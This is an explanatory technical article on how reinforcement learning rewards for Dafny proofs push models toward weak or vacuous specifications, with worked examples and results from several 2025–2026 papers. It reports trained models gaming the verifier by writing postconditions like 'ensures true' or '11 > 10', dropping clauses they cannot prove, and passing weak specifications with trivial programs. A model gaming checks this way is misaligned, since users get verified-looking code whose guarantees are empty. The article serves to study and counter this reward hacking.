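# Decoupling specification rewards from proof success in reinforcement learning for verified code

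## What are a specification and a proof, and how does reinforcement learning reward them?

Verified code is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal statement of its intended behaviour. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. Unlike a test suite, which runs a program on only some of its inputs, a proof covers every input within the statement's scope, so engineers have mostly reserved the method for compilers, kernels, cryptography and other code where one missed case can be very expensive. The work is slow, and *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Researchers are therefore interested in training language models to do it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a candidate, the verifier accepts or rejects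 it, and training makes accepted candidates more likely.

This scheme has a problem when the same model writes both the formal statement and the proof. A verifier accepts any valid proof, however undemanding the statement, so rewarding successful proofs also rewards the model for choosing statements that are easy to prove. Decoupling the two rewards means training the model so that what it learns about writing statements does not depend on whether the proof succeeded.

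### A program that returns the maximum

The method below returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or -1 if the array is empty. Its language is Dafny, which has a verifier built in. (The example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, with one extra invariant.)

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  // specification
  ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
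  ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
{
  // implementation
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  var i := 0;
  m := a[0];
  while i < a.Length
    // proof
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant m in a[..]
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
  {
    if a[i] >= m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the specification. They require that the result is -1 for an empty array, that it is one of the elements for any other array, and that no element exceeds it. The `invariant` lines are the part of the proof that somebody has to supply. A loop can run any number of times, so instead of stepping through it, the verifier checks that each invariant holds when the loop starts, that one pass through the body preserves it, and that the invariants imply the specification once the loop has ended. Here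 the loop ends with `i` equal to `a.Length`, which makes the last invariant identical to the last `ensures` clause.

Specifications outside textbooks are longer. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a median specification length of 16 lines for DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and 117 lines for SWE-Proof, which models changes to real Python projects.

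Now keep the program and vary the specification. The most extreme choice is the single clause `ensures true`, which is vacuous: it holds whatever the method returns. A weak but not empty choice keeps only the last of the three clauses, that the result is at least every element. The table sets these two against the complete specification on four wrong outputs. (The right answers are 5 for `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` and -1 for the empty array.)

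| Specification | 14 for `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 100 for `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 3 for `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 99 for `[]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous: `ensures true` | admits | admits | admits | admits |
| Weak: at least every element | admits | admits | rejects | admits |
| Complete: all three clauses | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The weak specification allows 99 for the empty array because there are no elements to compare it with. All three versions pass the verifier with the program above, and the weak one needs less proof because the invariant `m in a[..]` is unnecessary. When Dafny checks a method that calls `Max`, it uses the specification of `Max` and ignores the body, so with the weak version it cannot prove that the returned number is in the array.

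### Strength, soundness and completeness

In Dafny, an `ensures` clause states a postcondition, which is a condition on the output. A `requires` clause states a precondition, which defines the inputs that the guarantee covers. The Hoare triple {Pre} P {Post} combines the two. It holds when every execution of the program P from an input satisfying Pre terminates with an output satisfying Post.

It helps to think of specifications as sets. Call an input together with an output a behaviour, (x, y). A specification S admits the behaviour when Pre(x) implies Post(x, y). Write Beh(S) for all the behaviours that S admits and Beh(P) for those that the program P actually produces. One specification is then weaker than another if it admits everything the other admits and possibly more:

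S′ is weaker than S when Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(S′).

Some pairs of specifications can't be ranked by strength. In the example, "the result is an element of the array" allows 3 but not 100, while "the result is at least every element" allows 100 but not 3, so neither is weaker.

Loosening the postcondition weakens a specification, and so does *strengthening* the precondition, because that removes inputs from the guarantee. Adding `requires a.Length > 0` to `Max` permits any result on the empty array, and `requires false` permits any result on any input. Yan and colleagues give a test that a verifier can run to compare a new specification with a reference. The new specification is at least as strong as the reference if the reference's precondition implies the new precondition and if, on inputs that satisfy the reference's precondition, the new postcondition implies the reference's. Together, these implications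 guarantee that the new specification admits nothing that the reference excludes.

Soundness and completeness compare a specification with a program:

- S is sound for P when Beh(P) ⊆ Beh(S): it admits everything the program does.
- S is complete for P when Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(P): it admits nothing else.

All three specifications of `Max` are sound, but only the last is complete. When Dafny accepts a file, it has proved the first inclusion but has not checked the second, so `ensures true` passes with any program that terminates.

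A rejection tells the trainer less. Yan and colleagues note that Dafny's prover sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but never accepts an invalid one. So a rejected file may contain a false specification, or a true one with too few invariants, or one that ran into the time limit. (Even the promise about acceptance presumes an honest file. Dafny has an `assume` statement that tells the verifier to take a fact on trust, and `assume false` makes anything provable.)

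### What the user meant

Neither inclusion involves a third set of behaviours, the ones the user wanted. If a programmer types `<=` instead of `>=` in the comparison inside the loop, `Max` returns the smallest element. A model that reads this code carefully could write a sound and complete specification for returning the smallest element, and the verifier would accept it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives two explanations when an incorrect program verifies: the specification is too weak or, as in this example, the implementation has misled the model into encoding the wrong behaviour.

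A user may also accept outputs that the program never produces. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) uses a task that asks for the elements two inputs share, where `[4, 5]` and `[5, 4]` are equally good answers. An implementation returns only one of them, so a specification that is complete for that implementation would forbid the other. A user who did not care about order would not want that specification. Completeness is therefore a good measure of how tightly a specification describes a program, but only an indirect measure of whether it matches the user's intent.

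No automatic check closes this gap, because only the user knows the intended set (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, 2026). Tests can approximate that set. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written specifications for 581 programming-contest problems against known right and wrong answers, and the strongest of six models passed on 77.8% of the problems. Both papers define soundness and completeness relative to intent, which reverses the inclusions. They call a specification sound if everything it admits is intended. Here, both terms are relative to the program unless qualified.

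### Three verifiers and three training tasks

Most of the work on training uses one of three verification systems. Dafny translates the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects. Verus does much the same for Rust programs, using the solver Z3. In Lean, the author writes the proof explicitly, usually as a script of commands, and a small trusted kernel checks the resulting proof term. Models do better in the two systems that automate more of the proof. Tan (2026) reports in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, that models of the GPT-5 generation, taken together and without special training, solved 82% of the Dafny tasks in one benchmark, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

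Training tasks differ in how much of the file the model writes. Ma and colleagues give the model the specification, and an audit penalises any submission that alters a clause of it. In their annotation-repair task, the model also receives a correct implementation and writes only the proof. In their code-generation task, it writes both the implementation and the proof. The model can still exploit a specification that is too weak. One of Tan's tasks required only `result >= 0`, and a completion that returned 0 passed verification.

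Huang and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, instead give the model a finished program and have it write both the specification and the invariants. The specification must be sound for that program, which constrains it somewhat, but `ensures true` is sound for every program.

In the most open-ended task, the model starts from a description in ordinary language and writes the specification, program and proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes CLEVER, a benchmark that has this form but also requires the model to prove its specification equivalent to a reference. Tan observes that the parts can fail separately: code can compile but violate the intent, a specification can verify but be vacuous, and a proof can fail even when the code and specification are nearly right.

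The incentive to write undemanding specifications arises when the model writes the specification, whether for a given program or along with a new one, because its output then determines what the verifier has to check.

### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs. For each prompt, the trainer samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, and scores each one. The proof reward is the part of the score that depends on the verifier accepting the proof. An optional specification reward measures the quality of the specification. Tan's first Dafny run gave the model the specification and had no specification reward. A file earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled without verifying, and 0 otherwise. Any file in which the model tampered with the specification or switched verification off also earned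 0.

Tan, Ma, Huang and Yan all train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well a rollout will turn out and compares the result with the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

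A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

If four rollouts score 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 on Tan's scale (these scores are illustrative; Tan sampled eight), the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. The two files that compiled get a negative advantage despite their positive reward, because the group did better on average. If the other three rollouts had scored 0, the same 0.1 would have given an advantage of +1.73. If all four score the same, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the group's rewards provide no training signal. This is common early in training, when nearly every proof fails.

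The update makes the tokens of a rollout with positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with negative advantage less likely. In detail, it maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to push ρ further once it has moved by more than ε in the direction that the advantage favours. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

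The A in this expression is normally the same for every token in the rollout. *DeepSeekMath* sets it that way when the reward comes at the end of the output, and *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same rule. In a Dafny file that the model wrote itself, the `ensures` clauses and the invariants are all tokens of one output. If the verifier rejects the file because an invariant is missing, while other rollouts in the group pass, the update lowers the probability of the `ensures` clauses along with the rest of the file, even if those clauses are accurate.

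*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that gives a reward after each step of the output. This would not by itself separate the specification's reward from the proof's, because a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. For a postcondition at the top of the file, that sum would still include the reward for the proof below it.

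## Why does a shared reward favour weaker specifications?

Suppose a model writes a specification S and then a proof for it, and the trainer rewards both. Let q(S) be the specification reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of S without reference to the proof. Let V be 1 if the verifier accepts the file and 0 otherwise. The trainer can add the two, for a reward of q(S) + λV, where λ is the weight of the proof reward, or multiply them, for a reward of q(S)V, which is 0 unless the proof succeeds.

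V varies between attempts because the model samples a different proof each time. A sampled proof of S succeeds with probability p(S). If the model also writes the program, p(S) covers the program and the proof together. The average reward for S is q(S) + λp(S) under the sum and q(S)p(S) under the product. Either average can be higher for a mediocre specification than for an excellent one if the mediocre one is easier to prove.

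### How proof success reaches the specification tokens

The model writes its output in order, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

π(S, proof) = π(S) · π(proof | S).

A policy-gradient method changes the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the update splits into a part for the specification tokens and a part for the proof tokens. With the summed reward, the averages of these parts are

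- specification tokens: E[(q(S) + λp(S)) ∇log π(S)]
- proof tokens: E[λ∇p(S)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and S stays fixed inside ∇p(S).

The quality q(S) drops out of the proof part because every proof of the same S comes with the same q(S), so on average it can't make one proof more likely than another. The specification part still contains p(S), so under this joint credit the specification tokens become more likely partly because S was easy to prove. Decoupled credit would use E[q(S) ∇log π(S)] for the specification tokens and leave the proof part unchanged.

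With the product as the reward, the gradient for the specification tokens is E[q(S)p(S) ∇log π(S)] and the gradient for the proof tokens is E[q(S)∇p(S)]. The model now trains harder on proofs of good specifications, which helps, but p(S) still scales the credit for writing S. GRPO's normalisation within each group changes the size of the updates but does not remove p(S) from them.

So the incentive depends on how p(S) changes as the specification gets weaker.

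### Weakening never removes a correct program

Let S′ be weaker than S, and let P be a program that is correct for S and terminates on every input that S′ covers. Correctness for S means that Beh(P) ⊆ Beh(S), and "weaker" means that Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(S′). Put together,

Beh(P) ⊆ Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(S′),

so P is correct for S′ too. (The condition about termination rarely matters. Loosening a postcondition leaves the covered inputs alone, and strengthening a precondition only removes some.) The set of correct programs can therefore grow when a specification gets weaker but can never shrink. If the program is fixed and the model writes only the specification, the same line shows that a true specification stays true when the model weakens it.

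Adding the step that S implies S′ also turns any proof of S into a proof of S′. A prover with unlimited time could try every route, including the one through S, so it would never do worse on the weaker specification.

Real provers have limited time, and for them the rule is only a tendency. The best-known exception comes from induction, where a stronger statement can be easier to prove because the prover may also assume more. The following recursive method, an illustrative example, adds up the first n odd numbers:

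```
method SumOdd(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  if n == 0 { return 0; }
  var t := SumOdd(n - 1);
  s := t + 2 * n - 1;
}
```

When Dafny checks the body, it can assume only the postcondition for the inner call, so t = (n − 1)². The method's own postcondition then follows, because (n − 1)² + 2n − 1 = n². If the postcondition is weakened to "s is a perfect square", the method still satisfies it, but Dafny can now assume only that t is *some* square, which is not enough to prove that t + 2n − 1 is a square. With n = 5 and t = 4, for instance, the sum is 13, which is not a square. The real program never produces that combination, but the weaker postcondition doesn't rule it out. To complete the proof, the model would have to state the stronger fact somewhere else, for example in a helper method.

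Loops give the model more freedom because an invariant is separate from the postcondition, so the model can prove a weak postcondition with an invariant as strong as it likes. Ma and colleagues had to account for the help that strong invariants provide. They test a candidate proof by inserting facts from a hidden reference proof, each as an isolated assertion. If they had inserted a fact as an extra loop invariant, the verifier could have assumed it, which would have helped the proof being tested.

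No experiment covered here measures this tendency directly by holding the prover fixed and varying only the strength of the specification, but some evidence from verified code is consistent with it. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate programming problems into complete Dafny specifications. The model could write a correct implementation from these specifications alone, yet they did not pass the verifier. The benchmark therefore also includes weaker, incomplete specifications, which yielded verified programs for 2,174 LeetCode problems. The weaker specifications came from a separate pipeline with its own rounds of repair, so strength may not explain the whole difference.

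In Tan's first Dafny run, some of the specifications given to the model were already weak. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, and part of the gain came from programs that satisfied a weak specification without solving the intended problem.

Unit tests are a related case, because a test that correct code passes plays much the same role as a specification that a correct program meets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewarding a test only because correct code passes it encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. They offer this as a reason for their reward design, not as a measured result.

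### Two specifications for one program

The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the quality scores follow Huang and colleagues' measure, which is the share of known wrong outputs that a specification rejects. The weak specification says only that the result is at least every element. It rejects one of the four wrong outputs for `Max` in the earlier table, so q = 0.25. A stronger specification adds that the result for a non-empty array is one of its elements. It rejects three of the four (it still permits 99 for the empty array), so q = 0.75. The proof probabilities, 0.95 for the weak specification and 0.30 for the strong one, are invented, and the gap between them would suit a harder program than `Max`.

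| Expected reward | Weak | Strong | Strong scores higher once its proof probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone: q | 0.25 | 0.75 | any value |
| Sum with λ = 1: q + p | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Product: qp | 0.2375 | 0.225 | 0.317 |
| Staged: 0.20 + p(0.30 + 0.50q) | 0.604 | 0.403 | 0.598 |

The strong specification ranks first only when the reward is quality alone. The sum favours the weak one whenever λ times its advantage in proof probability exceeds its disadvantage in quality. With the product, the ranking depends on ratios instead. The weak specification is 3.17 times as likely to get a proof, while the strong one has 3 times the quality score, so the weak one receives a slightly higher reward.

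The product does handle the extreme case, because `ensures true` has a quality of zero and so earns nothing however easily it verifies. Under the sum, it earns 1.00, almost as much as the strong specification.

The staged reward in the last row follows Huang and colleagues, who give 0.20 for a file that compiles and, if it also verifies, another 0.30 plus up to 0.50 for quality. Most of the reward depends on proof success, so the strong specification needs a proof probability of about 0.60 before its expected reward exceeds that of the weak one. Huang and colleagues point out a related problem. Without further precautions, a vacuous specification that verifies would receive 0.50, while a meaningful one whose proof fails would receive 0.20. They therefore give zero to files with annotations such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. The weak specification here is not vacuous, so that penalty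 would not affect it.

Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight rollouts, four use a weak specification and all verify, while four use a strong one and only one verifies. The summed rewards are 1.25 for each weak rollout, 1.75 for the strong rollout that verified and 0.75 for each of the three that failed. The advantages are then +0.38 for each weak rollout, +1.89 for the strong success and −1.13 for each strong failure. The strong specification's tokens have an average advantage of −0.38, because they appear in the three worst rollouts as well as the best one. If quality were the only reward for the specification tokens, their advantage would be +1 in all four strong rollouts and −1 in all four weak ones.

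### What proof success says about a specification

There is a reasonable case for joint credit, because a proof shows that the program meets its specification, which many quality measures don't check. The postcondition `ensures false` rejects every wrong output, so the measure in the example would give it a perfect score. But it also rejects every right output, so no terminating program with at least one permitted input can meet it. The same is true of a pair of contradictory postconditions. Verification rejects both, but it does not catch contradictory *preconditions*, which permit no inputs and so let any program pass.

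Huang and colleagues removed this filter by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Dafny without the verification reward, so that rejecting wrong outputs earned credit whether or not the file verified. On their main benchmark, the average share of wrong outputs rejected was 29.4%, compared with 22.2% under the full reward. But the share of files that verified fell below 1.7%, the rate before any reinforcement learning. Some specifications in the files that failed to verify may have been true but unproved, and the experiment cannot separate them from false ones.

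That ambiguity limits what the trainer can learn from a failed proof. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of the specifications a model writes are true, and that false ones never verify. If the specifications are easy and the prover succeeds on 95% of the true ones, a specification whose proof fails has only a 5% chance of being true. If they are difficult and the prover succeeds on 30%, that chance is 41%, not far below the original 50%. In both cases, a successful proof shows that the specification is true. A failed proof is therefore much stronger evidence against an easy specification than against a difficult one, yet joint credit withholds the same proof reward from both.

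The product q(S)p(S) is arguably the right objective if a system gets a single attempt and an unproved specification is worthless to its user. It is then the expected quality of what the user receives, and the weak specification in the example is the better choice by a small margin. But this reasoning treats p(S) as fixed, whereas training is meant to raise it for strong specifications, and a model that has stopped writing them will not learn to prove them. The user may also need the stronger guarantee, in which case a proof of the weaker one is a poor substitute.

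Modular code provides a different argument for joint credit. When one method calls another, the verifier must prove the called method's specification when checking that method, and can assume it when checking the caller. Weakening the specification makes it easier to prove but less useful as an assumption. For example, Zeng and colleagues give a binary search whose postcondition requires only that the returned index lie between -1 and `a.Length`. The search itself verifies, but Dafny would reject a caller that reads `a[idx]` whenever `idx` is not -1. The postcondition permits an index equal to `a.Length`, one past the end of the array, so Dafny cannot show that the read is safe.

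A reward for verifying the whole file therefore gives the model some incentive to write strong specifications for methods that other methods call, and Huang and colleagues credit part of their gain in verification to this effect. However, these specifications only need to be strong enough to verify the callers. The monotonicity argument still applies to the outermost method, which nothing in the file calls, and the model can also weaken a caller's specification so that the caller needs less from the methods it uses. Checks such as array bounds still apply, because they come from the program.

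### Weakening is usually quicker to learn than proving

The proof probabilities in the example would change during training. If the model's success rate at proving the strong specification rose from 0.30 to more than 0.45, the sum would start to favour that specification. So the outcome also depends on how fast the model learns to prove specifications compared with how fast it learns to weaken them.

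Weakening has an early advantage over proving because it is often a very short edit. To weaken the strong specification of `Max`, the model deletes one `ensures` clause, and the proof then needs one fewer invariant. Proving the strong specification requires the full set of invariants, and the file fails if one is missing. When Yan and colleagues rewarded verification, their model left out the clauses that it could not verify.

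GRPO further favours weaker specifications. If all eight rollouts attempt the difficult specification and every proof fails, the model learns nothing from the proof reward. If one of the eight drops the difficult clause and passes, it receives the only proof reward in the group, so the first thing the model can learn from the verifier is to leave that clause out.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests how much a prover can lose from all-or-nothing rewards. They fixed the specifications, so weakening could not help. On DafnyBench tasks that required both a program and a proof, a model trained on a pass-or-fail reward verified 71.0% of held-out problems, against 93.5% for one that also received credit for partial proofs. (With a correct program supplied, the two were nearly equal, at 75.2% and 76.7%.)

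Partial credit alone would not remove the incentive. If the reward is the fraction of the model's own clauses that it proves, a model that has proved two out of three can get the full reward by deleting the third. Ma and colleagues prevent this by counting the required proof obligations from the given problem before the model begins.

Early weakening can also reinforce itself. The proof part of the gradient, E[λ∇p(S)], is an average over the specifications the model writes, so a specification it rarely writes contributes little. If the strong specification has a proof probability of 0.30 and rollouts come in groups of eight, about 73% of groups contain a successful proof of it when half of the rollouts attempt it, but only 22% do when a tenth attempt it. The model therefore gets less practice at strong proofs, when it would need more to reach the point where the preference reverses.

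*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance outside verified code, in training with several rewards at once, including on mathematical problems where accuracy competes with a length limit. When one reward was much easier than another, the model often maximised the easier one, and even a large weight on the harder one did not always correct this. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one had reached a threshold worked better. In verified code, that would mean rewarding a proof only if the specification was good enough. A specification below the threshold would then gain nothing from being easy to prove, but among those above it, the proof reward would still favour the easiest to prove.

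## Has the push toward weaker specifications been observed in verified-code training?

Researchers have observed the push toward weaker specifications, but its size is hard to determine. In two studies, researchers trained models to write specifications and invariants for finished Dafny programs, and measured the strength of the specifications separately from the verification rate. In both studies, they found that rewarding verification led to weak or empty postconditions, and changed the reward to prevent this.

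Other evidence is mostly indirect. Ma and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that found weakened specifications when models wrote both the specification and the code. Ma and colleagues fix the specification in their own experiments, so they cannot measure this tendency.

### Rewarding verification alone

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 3,000 annotated programs so that it could write valid Dafny, then applied GRPO on another 4,500 programs with four samples for each. Their first reward gave credit for files that compiled and for files that verified, but it did not measure the specification.

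The models learned to omit clauses they could not verify and to add clauses that are always true. One specification, for a method that sets up a game board, contained more than a dozen postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `11 > 10`, none of which mentioned the board. The added clauses do not change which behaviours the specification admits, so the harm comes from the omitted ones. In another example, a program searches an n-by-n grid for a cell marked `p`. The reference specification guarantees that the returned position is inside the grid and that the cell there contains `p`. After training on verification, the model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate lies between -1 and n − 1, which allows any cell in the grid, whether or not it contains `p`.

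Yan and colleagues responded by adding a subset reward, which pays when the model's specification is at least as strong as a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Dafny checks this with the two implications given earlier, which in symbols are:

- Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_new
- Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_new ⇒ Post_ref)

On the grid program, a model trained with this reward wrote that if both coordinates are -1 then no cell contains `p`, and that if neither is -1 then the cell at that position does. This also covers grids with no `p`, which the reference excludes. (As printed, it still has a gap. A position such as (-1, 3) satisfies both clauses, and the reference would reject it.)

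The table gives results on 512 held-out programs. Each cell shows the percentage of files that verified, followed by the percentage of specifications at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Verification reward | Verification and subset rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
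| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

With the verification reward alone, the share of the 3-billion-parameter model's files that passed verification rose by 37 percentage points, but the share of specifications that matched or beat the reference rose by only 4 points. Even that gain may not reflect better specifications, because the model also learned to write files that compile. Among files that compiled, the share was 30.0% before training and 31.1% after, calculated by dividing the published rates, and it changed by less than two points at every model size.

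Training made the models much better at passing the verifier with specifications that fell short of the reference, without making them worse at matching it. If only verified files can count as matching, as in the paper's chart for its harder benchmark, the share of verified files that matched the reference fell from 55% to 36% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 22% for the smallest model.

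On the same assumption, the strength score misses some weakening. Suppose the model used to write a strong specification and fail to prove it, but now writes a weak one and proves it. Neither file counts as a match, so the strength score stays the same while the verification rate goes up.

Yan and colleagues also plot the two rates over training and describe the strength rate as continuing to fall under the verification reward. But the final figures in the table are higher than the starting ones. Both could be true if strength rose early, as the model learned the syntax, and then declined.

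Adding the subset reward to the verification reward raised the strength rate by 9 to 19 points. The verification rate fell by 7 points for the largest model and by 27 for the smallest. This is roughly what one would expect if stronger specifications are harder for the same model to prove and small models have the most trouble.

Yan and colleagues also trained a variant with the syntax and subset rewards but no verification reward. Its specifications were comparable in strength to those of their main model, which had all three rewards. Its verification rate was modestly lower than the main model's but still above the starting model's. They then sampled 128 outputs per program and looked for meaningful postconditions that did not follow from the starting model's own 128 outputs combined. The variant produced at least one for more than 17% of programs, compared with about 8% for the main model.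 Their descriptions differ on whether this variant also dropped two regularisation terms, so the verification reward may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result fits the idea that rewarding proof success discourages a model from trying ambitious specifications.

### Scoring specifications with altered outputs

The subset reward is all-or-nothing, so once a specification is stronger than the reference, strengthening it further does not increase the reward. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference requires the item to be present if the result is true, but places no condition on a false result. A model trained with a subset-style reward added only the requirement that the result be true if the first item in the list matches. This made its specification stronger than the reference,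 so it received full credit. It rejected five of eight wrong behaviours, compared with two for the reference. A model trained with their more gradual reward specified that the result is true exactly when some item matches, which rejects all eight.

A language model helps build the wrong behaviours before training starts. It proposes inputs for one method in each file, and the program runs on them to produce the real outputs. The model then alters these outputs in ways that a careless specification might allow, such as an off-by-one result or a wrong value for an empty list. The programs are deterministic, so any other output for the same input is impossible. Five inputs with three altered outputs each would give 15 negative tests, but after removing duplicates and failures, most programs have about 12. The quality score q is the share of these tests that the specification rejects.

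During training, a file collects its reward in stages and stops at the first stage it fails:

- 0.05 if the trainer can extract a Dafny file from the output
- 0.15 if the file compiles
- 0.30 if it verifies
- 0.50 × q for rejecting negative tests

Huang and colleagues report that the policy quickly collapses to vacuous annotations, such as `ensures true`, when there is no penalty for them. In their setup, a file scores zero if it has a vacuous annotation, contains an `assume` statement or changes the program.

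Without the penalty, a vacuous specification is almost certain to earn 0.50. A perfect specification that verifies with probability p has an expected reward of 0.20 + 0.80p, so writing `ensures true` is the better strategy for any program where p is below 0.375. A penalty that targets particular forms of vacuous specification can also miss others, such as the postcondition in one of Yan and colleagues' examples that a sequence has at least zero elements, which is just as empty as `ensures true`.

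Huang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, starting from the models that Yan and colleagues had fine-tuned. For comparison, they also trained each one with a reference-based reward, which had the same stages but gave the last 0.50 only when the specification was provably at least as strong as the reference. They tested the models on 232 programs from DafnyComp, which combines several competition problems into one file. These programs average 227 lines and nearly six methods, so verification rates are far lower than in the previous table. Each cell gives the percentage of files that verified, then the average percentage of negative tests rejected, which Huang and colleagues call completeness.

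| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Reference-based reward | Negative-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.19 / 16.73 | 2.86 / 16.96 | 3.61 / 18.99 |
| 1.5B | 1.72 / 17.80 | 3.07 / 19.51 | 4.42 / 22.24 |
| 3B | 3.77 / 17.14 | 6.63 / 17.82 | 8.03 / 22.69 |
| 7B | 5.44 / 18.15 | 7.81 / 17.58 | 10.40 / 24.30 |

(These are averages over eight samples per program. The paper's headline gains at 7B, 50% for verification and 26% for completeness, are relative gains in the scores that use all eight samples together.)

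The negative-test reward did best on both measures at every size. With the reference-based reward, the 7B model's completeness ended slightly below its starting point, even though the reward included a term for specification strength.

Completeness has the same complication as the strength rate in Yan and colleagues' work. A file that does not compile scores zero, and reinforcement learning raised the share of compiling files by 10 to 17 points. Among files that compiled, the 7B model rejected 27.1% of negative tests before training, 22.5% after training with the reference-based reward and 31.0% after training with the negative-test reward. At 0.5B, the figure fell under both rewards, from 27.8% to 22.0% and 24.8%. Some of the fall may come from a change in the mix of files, because the programs that compile only after training are probably harder. Even so, the 0.5B model's overall completeness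 rose only because more of its files compiled.

### What happens when one part of the reward is missing

In the most direct test of the incentive, Huang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with one part of the reward removed at a time.

| Training | Verified | Negative tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the negative-test reward | 4.15% | 19.11% |
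| Without the verification reward | 1.56% | 29.42% |

Without the negative-test reward, the model receives credit for extraction, compilation and verification, but not for specification quality. Its specifications rejected a share of wrong outputs about three percentage points lower than the fully trained model's, but slightly higher than the starting model's. On the published score, then, training on verification did not weaken specifications.

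That comparison changes if it covers only the files that compile. About 66% of the starting model's files compiled, compared with 78% for the model trained with the full reward, and Huang and colleagues say the rate was similar for all the trained variants. If it was also 78% for the variant trained without negative tests, that variant's compiling specifications rejected about 24.5% of the tests, compared with 26.8% for the starting model and 28.5% for the full reward. This suggests a small loss of strength, but the evidence isn't firm. The mix of compiling files differs between models, and nearly all of the starting model's files failed to verify, so some of its postconditions may have rejected wrong outputs only because they were false.

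The ablation probably also understates the effect of a pure verification reward. Huang and colleagues list the two rewards as the only parts they removed, so the penalty for vacuous annotations apparently stayed on throughout. The variant without negative tests could still weaken its specifications, but not in the easiest ways, which the policy collapsed to when nothing prevented it.

The full reward also led to more verified files than the reward for verification alone, which seems odd if strong specifications are harder to prove. Huang and colleagues say this is because a method is easier to verify when the methods it calls have stronger specifications.

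The mechanism is real, but the ablation is weak evidence for it. With 232 programs and eight samples each, 4.42% is 82 files and 4.15% is 77. When the eight samples for each program are taken together, the full reward solved 17 programs and the variant solved 16. The comparison with the reference-based reward is more convincing, because the negative-test reward produced more verified files at all four sizes, including 193 versus 145 at 7B. However, those two rewards differ in other ways, including how often they give any credit for quality. The negative tests also score only one method per file. If that method calls others, the specifications of those other methods earn credit only by helping to prove the scored method. Comparing files with and without internal calls would be a better test of the explanation.

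### A verification gate is still joint credit

Huang and colleagues pay for quality only after the file verifies, so that the model doesn't earn credit for false specifications. This gate might look like a way to keep the two rewards apart, but it makes them depend on each other more. For a file that compiles, the expected reward of a specification S is

0.20 + p(S)(0.30 + 0.50q(S)).

The proof probability p(S) multiplies every part of the reward that differs between compiling specifications. That is why, in the earlier `Max` example, the weak specification, with a proof probability of 0.95, had an expected reward of about 0.60, while the strong one, with a proof probability of 0.30, had only 0.40.

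For the strong specification, a small increase in the proof probability p raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as an equal increase in quality q. This ratio, (0.6 + q)/p, grows as proofs get rarer. The gate therefore rewards quality least for the specifications that are hardest to prove.

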